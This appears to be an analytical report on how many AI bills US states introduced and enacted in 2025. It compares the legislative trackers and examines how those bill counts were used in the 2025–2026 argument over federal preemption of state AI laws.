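| Child safety | 72 | Automated decisions and high-risk AI | 29 |
| Biometrics and deepfakes | 64 | Government use | 22 |
| | | Employment | 13 |
| | | Health | 12 |

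Public-sector bills make up more than a fifth of the Florida data, while government use accounts for only 8% of the Brookings data. But the Florida theme is broader and includes 46 bills on education and 19 on health. Only 110 of its 223 bills concern government use in the narrower sense. Those 110 are about 11% of the whole Florida list, which is much closer to the Brookings share.

The Brookings and Florida figures differ more on deepfakes. A third of the Brookings measures concern elections, intimate images or child sexual abuse material. In the Florida data, biometrics and deepfakes together make up about 6%. Some deepfake bills are probably under other themes there, since 11 of the transparency bills concern elections. But even if all 72 child safety bills were about deepfakes, adding them and the 11 election bills would raise the share to only about 14%. The rest of the gap must come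 from smaller themes that the Florida brief does not list, or from an unusually high share of deepfake bills in the Brookings list.

Pluribus' reporting also exposes a problem in the Brookings data. Dawson and colleagues show no election or intimate-image bills signed into law by 27 June 2025, but Kentucky, South Dakota and New Jersey had all enacted such laws by April. New Jersey's could have been a carryover bill from 2024, which a list of 2025 filings would leave out. Brookings either missed the Kentucky and South Dakota laws or classed them under another subject. Its seven themes account for 16 of the 22 measures it lists as passed, so those laws could be among the other six.

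Neither dataset lists frontier models among its main themes, and the Brookings analysis treats chatbots mainly as a transparency issue. Pluribus gave both subjects plenty of space because they were new and contentious, and it gave government use of AI much less than the number of bills would justify. The articles are a good guide to what legislators had begun to argue about, but not to what most of the bills did.

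Party sponsorship is harder to compare. Democrats introduced 173 of the 260 Brookings measures, Republicans introduced 84, and the two parties introduced three jointly. Pluribus quoted Public Citizen on "strong bipartisan support" for deepfake bills and described the chatbot bills as the work of bipartisan groups. Both accounts can be true, because members of the two parties often file separate bills on the same subject and then vote for each other's. Dawson and colleagues themselves found interest from both parties in election deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. Sweeping regulation came mostly from Democrats, although the Texas bill that Pluribus used as its example of a comprehensive measure had a Republican sponsor.

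### Bills that fit two categories

If a legislature has ten bills on chatbots and ten on child safety, and six of them cover both subjects, it has 14 bills in all. A tracker that gives each bill every label that fits will list ten in each category, and a reader who adds them will get 20. A tracker that allows one label per bill will list ten in one category and four in the other, depending on which subject it puts first. Those counts add up to 14, but the smaller category leaves out six of its ten bills.

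The University of Florida team seems to have given each bill a single label, at least for sector, because the sector counts listed under biometrics and deepfakes add up to exactly 64. Byte Back's *AI Legislation Update* (2024) uses overlapping categories and includes a warning about the overlap. Its category for general AI bills includes rules that also apply to employers, so it overlaps with the category for automated hiring decisions.

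The Texas bill is an extreme case because it fits at least four of Pluribus' five groups from January 2025. Representative Giovanni Capriglione's 44-page proposal would have required reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, required that consumers be told when they were dealing with a high-risk system, banned the use of generative AI to make child pornography and created a testing programme for developers. The proposal later led to the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which appears in Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025) and has been in force since January 2026. Vermont's H.341 is a less extreme example. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* reports that it covers risks legislators usually divide between bills on foundation models (the general-purpose models behind many AI products) and bills on automated decisions.

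Counts of states overlap too. On 20 February 2026, a week after reporting companion chatbot bills in 29 states, Pluribus News reported mental health chatbot bills in "nearly two dozen". The two counts add up to more than 50, so some states must have had both kinds of bill.

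## How were bill counts used in the fight over federal preemption?

Supporters of federal preemption, in which Congress would override state AI laws, usually quoted the number of bills that states had introduced. Opponents quoted the much smaller number enacted. Both numbers were roughly right, but the best argument for preemption is based on one or two strict laws in large states and depends little on the number of bills. Pluribus News was cited by name at least once, as a source on the mood of state lawmakers.

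### From a ten-year moratorium to a federal floor

On 9 May 2025, Frazier and Thierer urged Congress in *1,000 AI Bills* to preempt state AI rules or at least pause new ones. Kevin Frazier was then a fellow at the University of Texas law school, and Adam Thierer works for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The following week, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, according to Tech Oversight's *Plot to Thwart State A.I. Laws Draws Condemnation From All Corners* (2025). MultiState reported at the time that the moratorium covered state laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, with four exceptions. Pluribus AM printed MultiState's total of 1,000 bills the same week as the committee vote.

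*State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reported that the moratorium's supporters had cut it to five years. The Senate then struck it on 1 July, according to Hung's *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (2026).

Republicans tried again that autumn. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported on 19 November that they were circulating new language. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) explained that they hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. This attempt also failed. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) reported that a draft executive order against state AI laws leaked at about the same time.

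President Trump signed the order on 11 December. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one works through federal agencies. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the attorney general was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The commerce secretary was to list the laws that conflict with federal policy and withhold some broadband money from the states that have them. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reported that the threat of these measures led Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills, even though the Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline for the list.

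On 20 March 2026, the White House published a framework that asked Congress for a national standard. The next week David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said Congress could pass a bipartisan bill within months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft on 4 June. It would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) specified that it covered state laws on AI development. In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill drawn from the draft, the FRONTIER Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).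 By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer and none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

Congress had not enacted a preemption law by 29 November 2026, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reviewed the year. In July, the Federal Trade Commission had proposed a policy statement under which federal rules might already preempt laws like Colorado's. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no such power. No court had settled the question. On 19 November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws stand and displace only weaker ones. Democrats take over the House in January, which should help that idea, but any bill must also survive a possible presidential veto, as Londono (2026) pointed out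 in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*.

### The argument from volume

The argument for preemption is that many bills will become many laws, that the laws will conflict, and that small companies will be least able to afford the lawyers. Frazier and Thierer calculated that legislators had introduced almost eight AI bills a day since the start of 2025. They also quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had told senators that week how hard it would be to comply with 50 sets of rules.

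That pace did not last. MultiState's total rose by only 127 between mid-May and 21 November, which is less than one bill a day.

Frazier and Thierer conceded that not all the bills would pass. They praised bills to study government use of AI and a Montana law protecting the right to use computing power, which is the sort of measure MultiState includes in its total. But they claimed that most state AI bills "look to preemptively regulate in some fashion". Gluck and colleagues later sorted NCSL's list and found that only 30% of the bills they classified set obligations for industry, which suggests otherwise. Frazier and Thierer may have had a broader definition of regulation that includes, for example, criminal penalties for deepfakes.

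A reply, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, appeared on the New York State Senate's website within days. It said the article had "elements of truth" but objected that Frazier and Thierer exaggerated the costs of regulation and played down the harm of having none.

In its fact sheet, the White House soon cited the count without its qualifications, stating that legislatures had introduced over 1,000 AI bills, "creating a patchwork of rules, disclosures, and reporting requirements", though bills that die in committee create no rules. Hendrix (2025) noted in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* that the 1,000 figure was in the leaked draft of the executive order but not the signed version. Sacks still repeated it at the signing ceremony.

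Sacks told the audience that over 1,000 bills were "going through state legislatures", that over 100 had passed and that 25% were in California, New York and Illinois. By 11 December most legislatures had already adjourned, so most of the 1,000 bills were dead or waiting to carry over to the next session. The 25% probably refers to bills filed. About a fifth of Americans live in those three states, so their share of the bills was not far above their share of the population.

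A month later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Sacks spoke of 1,200 different AI laws, according to Fortune (2026). That is close to the 1,208 AI bills MultiState counted in 2025, but about nine times the number that became law. His sentence began with "if", so he may have been warning about what would happen if every bill passed, though no legislature passes every bill.

The order also made the total less useful as an argument for preemption. Under the signed version, the administration's proposal to Congress may not preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety or on government's own use of AI. The University of Florida sorted NCSL's list and found 72 bills on child safety and 110 on government use in the narrow sense. So at least a sixth of the bills in a count of roughly 1,000 were of kinds that the White House had promised not to ask Congress to preempt.

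Opponents of preemption also cited the number of bills. When NCSL came out against the moratorium on 14 May 2025, it offered its count of about 550 bills as proof that states were leading on AI. Readers can take the same count as evidence that states are doing their job or are out of control, depending on their existing views of state regulation.

### How many of the bills became law?

Jared Hayden gave the fullest reply to Sacks in *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that wants stronger protection for children from chatbots. Using MultiState's figures, Hayden reported that states enacted 136 of 1,136 AI bills in 2025, or 12.0%. Only 26 of the 136 regulated AI companies directly, or 19% of the laws and 2.3% of the bills.

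The Consumer Federation of America, which campaigns for regulation, had made a similar case the previous September. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025) used a database from Vanderbilt University's AI Law Lab. The database held 1,065 bills that were active in 2025, and governors had signed 219 of them, or 20.6%.

In an article that the R Street Institute posted in early 2026, Frazier and Thierer wrote that more than 180 of over 1,200 bills had passed, crediting NCSL. Winters and Weiland also looked at a tracker from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, which lists only bills that apply to the private sector and are not limited to one industry. Pluribus News' *State lawmakers gear up for AI regulation battles in ‘26* reported that 9.5% of the bills in the Future of Privacy Forum's count had passed, which works out to 20 of 210.

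| Who gave the figure | Whose list | Bills in 2025 | Enacted | Share | Counted up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winters and Weiland | Vanderbilt | 1,065 | 219 | 20.6% | 11 August |
| R Street Institute | NCSL | Over 1,200 | More than 180 | About 15% | Not stated |
| Hayden | MultiState | 1,136 | 136 | 12.0% | 21 November |
| Winters and Weiland | IAPP | 56 | 6 | 10.7% | July |
| Pluribus News | Future of Privacy Forum | 210 | About 20 | 9.5% | October |

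Vanderbilt has 83 more laws than MultiState, and dates cannot explain the difference because MultiState had three extra months to add laws. The two lists are almost the same length, so the difference must come from which bills they include. Vanderbilt's researchers draw mainly on LegiScan, a service that collects legislative records, and Winters and Weiland describe the result as including "everything". Such a list will include budget bills, which add more to the laws than to the failures because legislatures have to pass a budget. Vanderbilt also counts any bill active in 2025, including those carried over from 2024.

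This is probably only part of the answer, because MultiState also counts some budget items. Someone would have to compare the two lists bill by bill to be sure.

The narrower counts are more useful for the argument about burdens, and they agree more closely with each other. MultiState counted 26 laws that regulate AI companies, the forum counted about 20 that affect them directly or indirectly, and IAPP had counted six by July. By any of these counts, an AI company had to worry about tens of new laws at most in 2025.

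Hayden also reviewed 276 AI laws from 2023 to 2025 and found that 33, again 12%, had rules specifically for AI developers or deployers. These 33 came from twelve states. The largest groups among the 276 included 82 laws on deepfakes and 43 budget measures. Hayden put 69 laws under consumer protection, which covers chatbots and automated decisions about jobs and housing. Some of these restrict government or restate existing law, but the count of 33 still looks low, because it is hard to believe that more than half of the 69 place no specific duty on a business.

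Winters and Weiland also used the Vanderbilt data to dispute the claim that big Democratic states would write the rules. States that Trump won in 2024 had 448 of the bills and 136 of the 219 laws. (This 136 is unrelated to MultiState's.) Governors in those states had signed 30% of the AI bills, compared with 13% in the other states.

That comparison is unfair to the other states because it stops on 11 August. California ranked 12th for laws signed in August, but its governor signs most bills in September and October. New York's governor had still not acted on the RAISE Act, the state's frontier model bill, when Pluribus wrote about it in November. Both states' frontier model laws, which AI companies minded most, came after the cut-off.

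Winters and Weiland also argued that 1,000 bills is "really not that much", about 0.4% of the nearly 250,000 bills that states consider in a legislative year. State Affairs counted only 135,500 state bills in 2025, which would make the share about 0.8%. Even a small share of all legislation can be expensive for one industry.

The opponents' arguments are also in some tension. Public Citizen warned that the moratorium would have blocked at least 200 state laws, from deepfake bans to rules for self-driving vehicles, Bloomberg Law reported. That count suggests states have been active, which weakens the argument that Congress has little reason to preempt them because only a few dozen state laws bind AI companies. Both numbers can be right, since the moratorium covered automated systems of all kinds and laws from earlier years.

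### One strict law may be enough

Thierer (2025) made a better argument to a House subcommittee in September 2025. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, he repeated the 1,000 figure but added that some states influence national markets far more than others. A company that cannot afford to leave California has to obey California's law. If offering a separate version of its product elsewhere costs too much, it will follow the strictest state's law everywhere, and voters in the other 49 states will live under a rule that their own legislators never approved.

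Several supporters of preemption argued that a few states could end up setting AI policy for the whole country. The White House fact sheet warned against letting the most restrictive states "dictate national AI policy". A January 2026 letter from Americans for Prosperity, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations*, argued that a few states could set "de facto national standards". Its signatories included Grover Norquist of Americans for Tax Reform and Gary Shapiro of the Consumer Technology Association. The letter was more careful than Sacks about the number of bills, which it put at "hundreds", and it asked only for temporary preemption of certain laws.

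A low rate of enactment does not resolve these concerns if one law is enough to bind the whole industry, even when 1,000 other bills die.

In September, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) rejected the argument that an outlier state was about to set national policy across AI. Only Colorado had passed a sweeping law, other states had declined to follow, and Colorado's leaders were already thinking about revising it. Colorado did replace the law before it took effect, but Carnegie's conclusion held up poorly on frontier models. California and New York enacted frontier laws within months, and Governor Kathy Hochul boasted that New York's set the "national standard", a爱 phrase Frazier and Thierer quoted. Carnegie had itself named model development as the area with the strongest case for federal rules.

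Frazier and Thierer overstate their case when they argue that even the richest labs cannot train a model to two different standards. They themselves describe the California and New York laws as mostly requiring disclosures, risk assessments and transparency. A company can file two reports about one model, which is a nuisance, especially for a small firm, but far less work than training the model twice.

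The case for preemption also rests on uncertainty. Frazier and Thierer worried that courts in several states might interpret terms such as "reasonable care" and "high-risk" differently. Pending bills add to the uncertainty because nobody knows which ones will pass. Going by Hayden's figures, a company would have had to watch 1,136 bills in 2025 to catch the 26 that regulated AI firms. Pluribus now charges $2,250 a year to follow one state, so all 50 would cost $112,500 before any discount. Google could easily afford that, but it would be a real expense for a start-up. Colorado is the best example of wasted effort, since companies had two years to prepare for duties that never applied. But they were preparing for an enacted law that the state kept changing, so the example is weak evidence of the burden that pending bills impose.

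Proposals in Congress have moved towards this narrower argument. The 2025 moratorium would have covered most state AI regulation for ten years. The June 2026 draft covered only laws on AI development, for three years. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties for developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its supporters still talk about avoiding a patchwork, as in the summary quoted by Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), but the Act would affect very few of the 1,208 bills of 2025.

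### Did anyone cite Pluribus News?

In their article on the R Street Institute site, Frazier and Thierer warned of an "avalanche" of state regulation in 2026 and quoted Pluribus's report that state lawmakers "say they feel even more emboldened". They cited NCSL for the number of bills, but their figure of over 1,200 is closer to MultiState's 1,208 than to the 1,033 bills that Gluck and colleagues found on NCSL's list.

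Frazier and Thierer also changed the context of the quotation. They wrote that lawmakers felt emboldened after Congress failed to set national guidelines, but Pluribus News attributed this to growing opposition from industry and Trump's efforts to preempt state laws. If Pluribus News was right, the push for preemption was helping to produce the legislation that Frazier and Thierer wanted it to stop. They left out the article's 9.5% passage rate and its report that legislators were turning to narrower bills. Their footnote dates the article to December 2024, nearly a year too early.

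Other uses of Pluribus's reporting had less to do with preemption. LexisNexis' September 2025 digest, *AI Industry Looking to Spend Big on State Races Next Year*, credited Pluribus for a story about three AI industry campaign groups that could spend over $100 million, largely on state races. R Street reposted a prediction Thierer made to Pluribus News of a "crazy-quilt" of chatbot rules, but in that case Pluribus was quoting the advocate.

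The documents that used the bill count did not credit Pluribus for it. None of the 53 footnotes in Thierer's testimony cites Pluribus. For the 1,000 bills, the testimony cites Thierer's own article with Frazier, as does a June 2025 report on preemption by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025). The text of that article names no tracker, and the article came out three days before Pluribus AM printed the number, so the newsletter cannot have been its source. Hayden credits MultiState, Winters and Weiland credit Vanderbilt, and the White House fact sheet gives no source. The newsletter came out in the same week as the House committee's vote, but there is no sign that one influenced the other.
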